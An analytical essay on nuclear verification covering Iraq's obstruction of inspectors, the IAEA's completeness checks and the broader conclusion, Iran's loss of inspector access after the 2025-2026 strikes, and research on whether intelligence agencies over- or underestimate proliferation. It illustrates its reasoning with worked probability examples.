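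According to Hymans's review of Harrer's book, Robert Einhorn, a former senior American official responsible for non-proliferation, admitted to Harrer that the United States had dragged out the IAEA's nuclear inspections to justify keeping the sanctions. This is one former official's recollection, and it does not show how consistently the government followed such a policy, but it fits what Albright said in public. If Einhorn was right, Iraq could not have earned a clean report simply by answering the inspectors' questions.

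The argument is weaker for the early years. When Saddam complained in August 1991 that he had given everything away, Iraq was still concealing much of what it had done, so the Security Council had good reason to withhold relief. France and Russia were willing to reward partial compliance. In April 1995 the Council offered to let Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine, but Saddam refused the offer until November. Pauly thinks his theory works best for 1993 to 1998, and concedes that it cannot explain why Saddam let inspectors back in during 2002, when he had less reason than ever to expect relief. Saddam may have felt safer admitting them because there was no longer a programme for them to find.

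Iraq also had secrets that had nothing to do with banned weapons. Saddam built many palaces, partly so that nobody could tell where he was, and even the commander of the troops guarding them needed written permission to enter. A ruler who feared assassination was likely to object to inspectors searching his palaces, whether or not he had weapons. A list of former weapons sites could also be used to choose targets for the next air strike.

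Saddam also seems to have misjudged what the Americans knew. According to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, he thought the agency was far better at spying than it was. If he assumed it already knew Iraq was disarmed, he would naturally have taken further questions as a pretext. Some of his scientists had thought the issue was only a ruse, so they were surprised when a former American inspector came after the war to ask them about old gaps in the accounts.

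### How much should the obstruction have counted?

Any of these motives could make a disarmed state obstruct inspectors. An example with invented numbers shows how much that should have mattered. Two analysts start out 80 percent sure that Iraq is armed (odds of 4 to 1), and both think an armed Iraq would be 90 percent likely to obstruct inspectors. They disagree only about how likely a disarmed Iraq would be to do the same.

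Suppose two analysts start with odds of 4 to 1 that Iraq has weapons, and both put the probability that an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors at 0.9. One thinks a disarmed Iraq might also obstruct them, whether to protect its palaces, because officials are frightened, or to cover up old lies, and she puts that probability at 0.7. Her likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.3, so seeing obstruction raises her odds to about 5 to 1. Her colleague thinks a government with nothing to hide would rarely obstruct, and puts the probability at 0.2. His ratio is 4.5, so his odds rise to 18 to 1.

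Inspectors then search and find nothing. Both analysts give this result a probability of 0.3 if Iraq was armed and obstructing, and 1 if it was disarmed, so each multiplies their odds that Iraq was armed and obstructing by 0.3.

| Estimated chance that Iraq is armed | Analyst who thinks a disarmed Iraq would often obstruct (0.7) | Analyst who thinks it would rarely obstruct (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 80% | 80% |
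| After the obstruction | 84% | 95% |
| After searches that find nothing | 61% | 84% |
| After the same searches, if the analyst treats them as uninformative | 84% | 95% |

The analyst who expects disarmed states to cooperate and ignores empty searches remains 95 percent sure that Iraq has weapons. Her colleague would reach 61 percent from the same events if he shared her view of obstruction but counted the searches. Either number could be wrong, but only the lower one reflects why a disarmed Iraq might obstruct inspections and the searches' failure to find weapons.

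The disclosures of 1995 showed how well Iraq could hide things, which gave analysts a legitimate reason to trust searches less. If the disclosures raised the probability that an armed Iraq would escape detection from 0.3 to 0.6, the lower estimate would rise from 61 to 76 percent. Iraq faced the cheater's dilemma, because telling the truth about its past made it harder for later inspections to clear it.

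Even a 61 percent probability means more likely than not, which supports Jervis's view of what careful analysts would have concluded. But another round of searches that found nothing could have lowered the estimate below half.

The CIA later accepted much of this criticism. In a January 2006 review obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), the agency faulted its analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". It wrote that they had spent too little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed and that most of what it was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate (quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing*, 2012).

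In his February 2003 speech, Powell cited an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove mentions of "nerve agents" wherever they came up. Powell took this as proof of obstruction. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a Pentagon study of Iraq's records concluded that he and the intelligence agencies had misread it. A commander might give such an order to hide nerve agents, or because he had none and feared how inspectors would interpret old paperwork.

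### What Saddam still wanted

Saddam still wanted the weapons. According to the Survey Group, he meant to wait until sanctions had ended and the economy had recovered, then concentrate on ballistic missiles and battlefield chemical weapons. He also hoped to develop a nuclear capability step by step. His main reason was Iran, though he also wanted to balance Israel and gain influence in the Arab world.

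The group based this largely on what Saddam's subordinates said. Aziz told its interviewers that Saddam remained fully committed to getting a nuclear weapon, and the presidential secretary said Saddam had implied that Iraq would resume its programmes after sanctions. But Iraq had no written plan and no group of officials working on one. Saddam asked only occasionally whether particular programmes could be revived, and nobody claimed he had an explicit strategy.

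The Survey Group thought the lack of documents fit a secretive ruler who knew that inspectors would look for them. This is plausible, but it resembles the reasoning that had misled analysts before the war. The testimony of people who had known Saddam for decades is better evidence, although some of them were trying to avoid prosecution. It makes it quite likely that he had a general wish to rearm, but it is much weaker evidence of when he would have acted or how far he would have gone.

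Most American agencies had made a similar judgement in 1993, according to the *Case Study*. They expected Iraq to speed up its nuclear effort rapidly if sanctions ended, especially if inspections stopped too. If the Survey Group was right about Saddam's intentions, his most urgent aim was to end the sanctions, and any new weapons programme would have put that at risk. He would therefore have had a strong reason not to build weapons while the sanctions lasted, even if he wanted them later. In that case, the 1993 judgement could have helped the agencies avoid their mistake about his capability in 2002.

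After the Survey Group reported, President Bush said it had shown that Saddam kept "the knowledge, the materials, the means and the intent" to produce weapons, according to Arms Control Today. The group had found intent and some remaining expertise, but it also found that Iraq's capability was essentially destroyed in 1991. Vice President Cheney said that Saddam would have resumed building weapons as soon as sanctions ended.

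A Yale University expert on the inspections disputed this in the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons*. He said that ending the embargo would not have left Iraq free to rearm, because the Security Council's resolutions required UN monitoring to continue. Saddam would have had to rebuild his programmes with inspectors still in the country, or expel them and alert everyone to what he was doing. The protection this offered would have depended on whether the inspectors could detect work that Iraq had not declared.

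## Can inspectors now show that a state is hiding nothing?

IAEA inspectors had long tested whether a state's declaration was correct, meaning that the listed material existed and was in peaceful use. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, governments wanted them to test also whether the declaration was complete, meaning that the state had left nothing out.

Measurement can show whether a declaration is correct, but to judge whether it is complete, an inspector has to look for something that may not exist, without knowing its size or location. Rockwood recalls that Hans Blix, who ran the Agency before he led the later UN inspections in Iraq, conceded during the reforms that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance of completeness. The Agency said the same about Iraq in 2003. Its search had found no signs of a revived nuclear programme, so it was highly confident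 that there wasn't one. This turned out to be correct, though the search had not proved it.

### The reforms

At the end of 1993 the Agency's staff began a set of reforms called Programme 93+2, which they presented to the Board in 1995. Some of the measures relied on powers the Agency already had. Rockwood considers the most important of these to be a change in how analysts assessed evidence. Instead of evaluating each plant separately, they would look at a country's nuclear programme as a whole and ask whether the parts fitted together. For example, a new uranium mine, imports of special pumps and a large power line to an empty valley might each have an innocent explanation, but together they would give an analyst reason to ask about an enrichment plant.

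Inspectors also use environmental sampling, which tests material such as dust or soil for traces of undeclared nuclear work. Iraqi officials presumably feared such a test when they had the topsoil removed at Rashdiya. A trace can show that someone handled nuclear material at a site, but not what they wanted it for. A clean sample is weaker evidence, because the state may have scrubbed the site, or the inspectors may have gone to the wrong one.

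Other measures needed new legal authority and became the model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. Some states have asked why the Agency needs the Protocol if the older agreements already require a check on completeness. Rockwood answers that those agreements do require it but provide few tools for carrying it out, and that the Protocol gives inspectors a better chance of noticing secret work early.

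A few governments accepted that the Agency could follow up signs of undeclared work but denied that it could look for them. Blix compared this to a man who searches for his lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there. A rule against looking would also make the Agency's findings worthless as reassurance, since inspectors who never search would report no signs of secret work whether or not a country was hiding any.

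### The broader conclusion

Each year the Agency concludes for some states only that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For others it draws what it calls the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", in the words of an IAEA summary for 2024. The word "all" means that the Agency also vouches that the state has no unreported material.

To support this, analysts need to find no sign that the state diverted declared material and, in the words of an IAEA (2025) report on Iran, "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities". They combine the state's own declarations with inspection results and other information. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples,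 ran nearly 1,400 cameras, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals. But most of this work concerns places that states have declared.

The Agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. It also drew the conclusion for 75 states for 2024, when 182 states had comprehensive agreements and 137 of those also had the Protocol. So the Agency vouches that declarations are complete for fewer than half the states with comprehensive agreements.

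The IAEA can draw no conclusion about states with an outdated version of the small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA explains that the old text suspends the state's duty to submit an initial report and the Agency's right to carry out verification there. Most of these countries probably have nothing to hide, but the Agency has no good basis for confirming that.

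A state that receives the broader conclusion may get fewer inspections. If the Agency is satisfied that a country has no secret plant for extracting plutonium, for example, it could visit an ordinary power reactor there once a year instead of four times. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, because used fuel is of little use for a bomb without such a plant. But if the Agency has missed a secret plant, it will also be checking the fuel less often.

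Repeated clean results can be less reassuring than they seem. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reports that the United Arab Emirates has received the broader conclusion for a fourth year. Suppose an imaginary state in the same position has a 5 percent prior probability of hiding a programme, and each year's evaluation would catch a hidden programme half the time. If the four evaluations were independent, four clean results would cut the probability to about 0.3 percent. If the programme went undetected for a reason that never changes, such as a site that no satellite image or informant has revealed, the later evaluations would add nothing to the first, and the probability would stay at about 2.6 percent. Most states probably fall between these two cases, because new information arrives each year but some blind spots remain.

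### Does judging the whole state invite bias?

When analysts assess a state as a whole, they can also plan different inspections for different states, an approach the Agency calls the state-level concept. In 2012 Russia openly challenged it, and other governments shared some of its concerns. They thought the Agency might make political and subjective judgements about countries. They wanted to know what information it considered relevant, and whether its staff could adopt the approach without approval from the Board or from the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states. Some suspected that officials were deciding each country's inspection plan in private.

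The Agency replied in August 2013 with an 11-page report on how its staff had developed the approach. Rockwood, an Agency lawyer until that November and so defending her own institution, says the concept was only a new name for an established practice. The staff had presented a framework for tailored inspections to the Board in 2002, and they consulted the state concerned when drawing up each plan. Nobody seriously objected in the following ten years, and from 2006 the General Conference urged the Agency to use such plans. She also points out that Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement and had supported the earlier reforms.

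These points show that the approach was neither new nor secret, but an established practice can still be biased. A better defence is that the older system was not even-handed in any useful sense. It treated similar plants alike, so inspectors spent their time wherever states had declared the most material. Iraq received two visits a year under those rules, although other governments already suspected it of wanting a bomb.

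Bias is still a risk, partly because some states attract far more attention than others. Suppose any outside report about an honest state has a 5 percent chance of looking like a sign of secret work, even after analysts have checked it. If the Agency receives two reports about an obscure country, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one will look suspicious. If it receives twenty about an equally honest country with powerful enemies, the chance is about 64 percent. Analysts can correct for this if they record how many reports they examined and who supplied them, and don't count only the ones that looked bad. The critics' request for clearer definitions was reasonable, whatever their motives, because an agreed standard makes this kind of error easier to notice.

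### States that helped and a state that refused

South Africa had built nuclear weapons and given them up. In September 1991 the IAEA's Board and General Conference asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's inventory of nuclear plants and material was correct and complete, and the country helped inspectors confirm that it was. Iraq had also got rid of its weapons, but it did so in secret and destroyed many of the records, so it could not easily support its account even after that account became true.

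Help of this kind is good evidence because, unlike a promise to cooperate, it is hard for a cheating state to fake. A state that opens its records, sites and staff to inspectors gives them many chances to find a contradiction. Suppose inspectors make ten independent checks, each with a 20 percent chance of exposing a false account. A false account would pass all ten about 11 percent of the time, while a true one would nearly always pass, so this result would be roughly nine times as likely for an honest state as for a dishonest one. A state that permits only one such check can't earn nearly as much trust, even if it is telling the truth.

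North Korea had a safeguards agreement identical in substance to South Africa's, but its first declaration, in 1992, was false. Inspectors found an anomaly that made them doubt the declaration was complete, and Blix reported it to the Board in February 1993. The Board called access to further information and locations "essential and urgent", but North Korea refused it. The inspectors could therefore tell that something was wrong with the declaration but could not establish what was missing.

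Syria's government under Bashar al-Assad left questions about the site that Israel bombed in 2007 unanswered for years, but its successor cooperated. In *Syria*, a British statement to the Board, Farrey (2026) credits that cooperation and the Agency's persistence with establishing, after fifteen years, that Assad's government had built an undeclared reactor there. Inspectors still don't know where the nuclear material came from, and Syria has yet to bring an Additional Protocol into force.

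Romania's undeclared plutonium work also became known only under a new government. New rulers do themselves little harm by exposing their predecessors' secrets, and may gain goodwill. A government that would have to admit its own deception has much less reason to help.

### Iran before the attacks

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. It signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it until February 2006 without ratifying it. It applied the Protocol again under its 2015 nuclear deal with other governments, then stopped in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the Board, inspectors could no longer make the wider visits that the Protocol allows and had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges.

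In the same month, Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to send the Agency design information for a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Under the original rule, a state normally had to do so only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, so it could be far along in building an enrichment plant before inspectors learned of it. Iran is the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply the newer rule.

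Inspectors also had unanswered questions about Iran's past. In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked for a full assessment, which the Agency delivered the following May as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). According to a summary by Nonproarchive (2025), an online document archive, Iran had given no technically credible explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The Agency judged that all three places had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also complained that Iran had sanitised sites and excluded experienced inspectors.

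Newsday reports that the Agency and Western governments believe Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that the weapons work had halted, and the Agency assessed the past work in 2015. Iran has always denied seeking a bomb. If the Agency and Western governments are right, Iran once wanted a weapon, or at least the ability to make one, and lied about it. It is therefore reasonable to start out more suspicious of Iran than of a state with a clean record. But a government that stopped such work in 2003 may have given up the aim or may have been waiting for a better time, and evidence about the old sites can't show which. Hiding the old work also doesn't prove that newer work exists. Saddam Hussein, for example, hid records of propellant that Iraq no longer had.

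On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the Agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It did not find that Iran was building a weapon, and Grossi said that month that he could not affirm any systematic effort to make one.

Iran drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of proof. The Permanent Mission of Iran's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* argued that "the absence of any evidence of diversion to military purposes" reaffirmed that Iran's programme was peaceful. This argument was weak because Iran had barred inspectors from its centrifuge workshops and from wider visits for four years. It would have been strong if Iran had let them look everywhere. Iran later also accused the Director General of partiality, as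 Alvira (2026) describes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*.

### What inspectors lost

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding. The Agency then stopped its work in Iran, for safety reasons and with Iran's agreement. The United States struck three sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. By the end of the month the Agency had withdrawn all its inspectors. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the Agency stopped its work a second time.

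Satellite pictures from that March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's working nuclear power station. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) says the attackers have made no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. That may be true of the scale of the attacks, but it does not mean the sites were safe.

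The table shows how much inspectors could check in each period.

| | Before 13 June 2025 | July 2025 to February 2026 | March to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60 percent | Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of an estimated 440.9 kg | No access | No access |
| Plants hit in June 2025 | Access | No access | No access |
| Undamaged declared sites | Access | At least one visit to each, except an unfinished power station | Bushehr only |
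| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | First visit planned | No access, exact location unknown | No access, exact location unknown |
| Centrifuge workshops | No access since February 2021 | No access | No access |
| Wider visits under the Additional Protocol | None since February 2021 | None | None |

Before the attacks, the Agency already knew little about undeclared work but a great deal about declared uranium. It had verified about 98 percent of the stock enriched up to 60 percent and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. That stock contained up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The Agency's traditional goal is to check such material every month, but by November 2026 inspectors had not seen it for seventeen months.

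Iran told the Agency about a new plant at Isfahan shortly before the war. Inspectors were due to examine it in June 2025, but cancelled because of the attacks. Iran has since said that the plant was attacked, but inspectors can't confirm this because they don't know exactly where it is. They also don't know whether it contains nuclear material.

### Attempts to get back in

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency, which replied that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, including its location, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

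In late January 2026 the Agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Iran answered that the attacks and the threat of more had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Meanwhile, the Agency had seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 percent. It asked to visit, and Iran refused. The vehicles could have been moving uranium, reinforcing a tunnel or doing something unrelated, and an inspector could probably have found out which within a day.

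Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 26 February to advise on verification. The new attacks began two days later. That June the two sides signed a memorandum of broad agreements in principle to end the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) shows that Grossi expected inspections to follow. Inspectors visited Bushehr in June and again in September, but no other sites. Some news reports, including JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, have described the September visit as the only one since June 2025, but the Agency's own report contradicts this. Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian uranium, so a visit there reveals almost nothing about the material that worries other governments.

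In September the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral of Iran in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Speaking for Britain, France, Germany and the United States, Farrey (2026) said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* that the Board had delayed this mandatory step for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate.

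### Why "cannot conclude" settles neither guilt nor innocence

In a report of 13 November 2026, quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, the Agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of the material Iran had declared. It urged Iran to take "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return. Iran replied that inspections could not resume while the United States was threatening to attack it. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that Iran, Russia and China set out the conditions in a joint statement a few days later. Hostilities and threats would have to end, and Iran would need credible guarantees against further attacks.

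The Agency's sentence has two negatives, and readers can easily mistake it for an accusation. It describes what inspectors know. They have been kept away from the uranium since June 2025, so they would have to write the same thing whether Iran had moved all of it to a secret workshop or left every container where it was. The sentence therefore has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change a reader's estimate of Iran's guilt. It should also make the reader much less certain of the things inspectors used to confirm.

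Such a gap can have an innocent cause, as it does in Ukraine. According to the European Union, the Agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 because conditions outside the country's control prevent inspectors from checking some of its declared material. The Agency found no indication of a weapons concern there. Iran's case differs because its own government is refusing access, which is some evidence about its intentions.

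How much Iran's refusal to admit inspectors proves depends on how many honest states would refuse in its position. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a 2 December editorial, assumes that almost none would. It argues that "a regime with nothing to hide has every reason to let the inspectors in", and that each day of refusal confirms that Iran has plenty to hide. Observers made the same argument in 2002 about Iraq, which had obstructed inspectors for years but had no weapons of mass destruction.

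An honest Iran would also have a reason to refuse inspections, one that applied only partly to Iraq. Iran's mission in Vienna says an attacker could use inspectors' findings to choose targets. The Board has asked the Agency to report the locations of Iran's enriched uranium, and the United States, which bombed the sites and is still fighting Iran, receives those reports. A government that wanted to keep its uranium only for bargaining would hesitate to tell its enemy where to find it.

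Invented numbers can show how the attacks made a refusal weaker evidence of cheating. Suppose that in peacetime eight in ten cheating states and two in ten honest ones would refuse an inspection. Someone who thought cheating and honesty equally likely would be 80 percent sure of cheating after a refusal. Now suppose that after a bombing campaign nine in ten cheating states and six in ten honest ones would refuse. The same person would be only 60 percent sure, because many more honest states would refuse.

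Fear of attack does not explain everything Iran has done. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol four years before the bombing, and it was evasive about the three old sites before then too. Since February 2026 it has shut inspectors out of undamaged places such as the research reactor in Tehran, whose location is already known. The four Western governments say no technical obstacle now prevents inspections even at the damaged sites. These refusals count against Iran more than its refusal to reveal where the uranium is, though a wish to trade access for an end to sanctions or the war could explain many of them.

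Iran has since added another condition. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). JNS's *Iran* reports that he also said Iran had built underground sites because of the threat of attack, not to hide anything. A threatened state would build such sites for either reason, so they are poor evidence of which one applies.

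The bombing of Iran deprived other governments of their best source of information about its uranium. Until June 2025, inspectors had kept an unbroken record of the declared stock, which the Agency calls continuity of knowledge. If they return, they will have to measure what they find and compare it with an estimate made before the attacks. A shortfall of about 42 kilograms, less than a tenth of the stock enriched up to 60 percent, could contain enough uranium-235 for one significant quantity. The missing uranium might be buried under rubble, have leaked from broken containers, or be in an undeclared workshop. Before the attacks, a gap that large would have been strong evidence of diversion, but now Iran might be unable to explain it even if it had diverted nothing.

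## Which of the two errors is more common?

Outsiders can't yet tell whether they are judging Iran too harshly or too leniently. Older cases are easier to assess, because archives have opened and most of the programmes have either produced a bomb or ended. Several political scientists have used these cases to count how often intelligence agencies were wrong about nuclear weapons and in which direction. Some conclude that agencies mostly underestimate and others that they mostly overestimate, largely because they counted different things.

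### Mostly underestimates

Alexander Bollfrass, a political scientist, spent several years in archives comparing how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence had tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science website, he reported that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He also reported that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. By this count, the American mistake about Iraq in 2002 was highly unusual.

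Bollfrass also found that agencies did better where the IAEA's inspections were stricter. He thinks inspectors make secret work harder to hide even when they check only the accounts of declared plants. Agencies did worse on large programmes and, more surprisingly, on those that relied on imports, which ought to be easier to trace. American and British intelligence watched A. Q. Khan buy equipment abroad for Pakistan early in his career but underestimated Pakistan's progress.

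In an older case, the United States underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American agencies thought 1953 was the most probable date, and Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime American bomb project, predicted it would take twenty years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

The article for Good Authority doesn't explain how Bollfrass decided whether an estimate was correct, so the 90 percent figure is hard to interpret. Most countries never try to build a bomb, so an agency that answered "no" every time would be right about most of them while missing every real programme. A CIA essay on the limits of prediction similarly argues that forecasts that simply extend a trend are often right, which gives analysts false confidence and leads them to miss the moment when a country changes course.

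### India and Argentina

Bollfrass's method is easier to see in a smaller study, *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (2021), which examined American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. He counted only complete analyses of how close a country was to nuclear weapons, issued collectively by an intelligence service or other government body for senior decision-makers. This left out most routine reporting. He also excluded public statements, because officials might have shaped them to suit a policy. He then compared each assessment with what historians now know and gave his verdict without a numerical tally.

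India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, called the explosion peaceful, and decided to build an arsenal only in 1989. Western agencies made both kinds of mistake about it. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American agencies thought India would more likely than not decide to develop weapons within a few years, and could make about a dozen by 1970. India built no such arsenal for another two decades. In 1969 British analysts made the opposite mistake. They thought India was unlikely to start a weapons programme in the next five years unless it expected a large Chinese attack, and they promised at least six months' warning of a full test. American agencies did better in August 1972, when they saw a roughly even chance that India would test a device within several years and call the test peaceful. They then paid less attention to India, and neither government gave warning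 of the 1974 explosion.

That October, American analysts judged that India would probably arm itself and might already have begun. India did not turn its device into a usable weapon during the 1970s. Bollfrass attributes this overestimate partly to analysts compensating for their failure to foresee the explosion, much as the surprise of 1991 later influenced American judgements about Iraq.

Some of these estimates are hard to score. A 1969 British report predicted that India would not "develop a nuclear capability" within five years, and India exploded a device after five years and four months. The prediction was literally correct, but Bollfrass points out that India did want to use the option that the report had called unlikely. He also counts a December 1964 CIA paper as correct because it predicted "a good chance" of an Indian weapons programme within a few years. A stricter judge could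 disagree, since India did not formally restart work on a device until 1972.

Foreign analysts were mostly right about the Argentine government's aims but missed an important plant. Argentina began a secret uranium enrichment project near Pilcaniyeu in 1978 and announced it in November 1983. Only about a dozen people in the country knew about the whole project. In 1979 British analysts, who did not know about the plant, reported no evidence that the government intended to make weapons. Bollfrass considers that a fair conclusion. The CIA claimed in 1985 that it had known of the plant since 1981, but its earlier assessments had not mentioned it. A former Argentine official recalled that an American attaché had asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite pictures, and that his hosts staged a visit "in which everything was camouflaged".

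Many scholars have since taken the plant's secrecy as a sign that Argentina wanted a bomb. Bollfrass thinks the uranium was probably for naval propulsion, and that nationalism and resentment of American policy explain the secrecy better. If he is right, some analysts might have made a worse mistake had they found the plant, by falsely accusing Argentina of seeking a bomb.

### Did better information help?

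Bollfrass used India and Argentina to test several explanations for agencies' errors. One was that analysts overestimate a country if they think it has a rival seeking nuclear weapons. He found some support for this in the Indian case, where analysts gave too much weight to China and later Pakistan, but none in the Argentine case.

A country's attitude to treaties was more useful evidence, especially when it refused to join one. India declined to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and resisted broad safeguards on imported equipment. Analysts correctly inferred from this that it wanted to keep a weapons option, but they couldn't tell when it might use it. Argentina refused similar commitments, mainly out of national pride, and so attracted more suspicion than its aims deserved.

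India's promises misled analysts, who assumed it would not use material from foreign-supplied reactors in an explosion. But India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. It had openly argued that a peaceful underground explosion would not break its supply agreements. British analysts had written about the possibility that India would evade the safeguards on Canadian reactors, but they removed that passage before sharing their assessment with allied agencies.

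Analysts could describe plants and equipment better when they had more information, but more information about intentions did not reliably improve their judgement. India was an open democracy and did not hide its facilities, so analysts had plenty of signals and had to decide which mattered. An American inquiry after India's 1974 nuclear explosion found that the few reports pointing to India's intentions had received little attention, and that intelligence collectors had each assumed someone else was responsible for finding hard evidence.

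In 1985, West German intelligence passed on an unconfirmed report that the Indian government had told scientists to keep working on a thermonuclear weapon and to prepare a test that could quickly follow a Pakistani one. India's nuclear establishment was pressing for weapons, but according to Bollfrass, the prime minister personally opposed them and was probably using a review committee to hold off their supporters. A source inside the nuclear establishment could have reported its wishes accurately and still given a false impression of what the government would do.

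### Mostly overestimates

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about American intelligence. He examined its analyses of sixteen countries that scholars think pursued nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. He judged that the United States had overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine of them, according to Koch's *Weapons grade*, a 2010 profile in the University of Chicago's magazine. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that also covered sixteen countries, found that overestimates were much more common than either underestimates or correct estimates. It attributed this mainly to the influence of existing policy. Montgomery and Adam Mount published an article on the same question in 2014.

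Montgomery offered North Korea as an example of policy influencing analysis. American warnings about a secret enrichment programme there had become more ominous in the early 2000s, just as relations worsened, and in mid-2010 he thought the claim doubtful. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a large hall of centrifuges. This made North Korea a much weaker example of an overestimate, though it did not prove that the warnings of 2002 had been accurate about the programme's size at the time.

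Global forecasts also tended to predict too much proliferation. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed predictions by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found them persistently inaccurate, with most too pessimistic. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found a similar bias towards false positives among national security officials.

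### Why the studies disagree

Most of Montgomery's overestimates are not false accusations, because he chose countries that scholars think did seek weapons. An agency that thinks such a country is two years from a bomb when it is ten years away has overestimated the country's progress but has not accused an innocent country. A study of real programmes also leaves out countries that agencies suspected but that never had a programme.

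Even for one country, the result depends on what a researcher scores. Before 1991, American analysts were roughly right about when Iraq might get a bomb but badly underestimated the number of sites, so a researcher scoring dates would record that case differently from one scoring facilities. A researcher who gives each country one score would have to combine the overestimates of India in 1964 and late 1974 with the failure to predict its nuclear explosion in between. Scoring each estimate separately would record all three, but a country that analysts assessed twenty times would then have twenty times the weight of one they assessed once.

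Researchers don't agree on which countries had programmes either. The 2006 conference paper counted twenty-five states as having tried to develop nuclear weapons. Hymans counts only seventeen projects, because he requires a clear commitment to build a bomb at the highest political level. *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) warns that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, and that researchers seldom test whether their findings hold with different dates. A warning issued in 1965 could count as a false alarm or an early success, depending on when a researcher thinks the programme began.

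Agencies that judge by capability will usually overestimate how many countries will seek nuclear weapons, since many more countries could build a bomb than decide to. The same agencies may underestimate the progress of a country that has decided to build one, because it has good reason to hide its work.

### American predictions from 1957 to 1966

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored judgements in American National Intelligence Estimates issued between 1957 and 1966 about whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. He counted analysts as right if something they thought more likely than not happened within the period they specified, or if something they thought less likely than not didn't happen. He could test 199 judgements this way. He left out another 54 because analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", which are compatible with any outcome.

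The percentages in Miller's online appendix make it possible to work out how many mistakes analysts made in each direction.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 21 of 43 (49%) | 135 of 156 (87%) |
| Analysts wrongly predicted a move towards weapons | 18 | 8 |
| Analysts wrongly predicted restraint | 4 | 13 |
| Share of cases of restraint that analysts got wrong | 72% | 8% |
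| Share of moves towards weapons that analysts missed | 22% | 23% |

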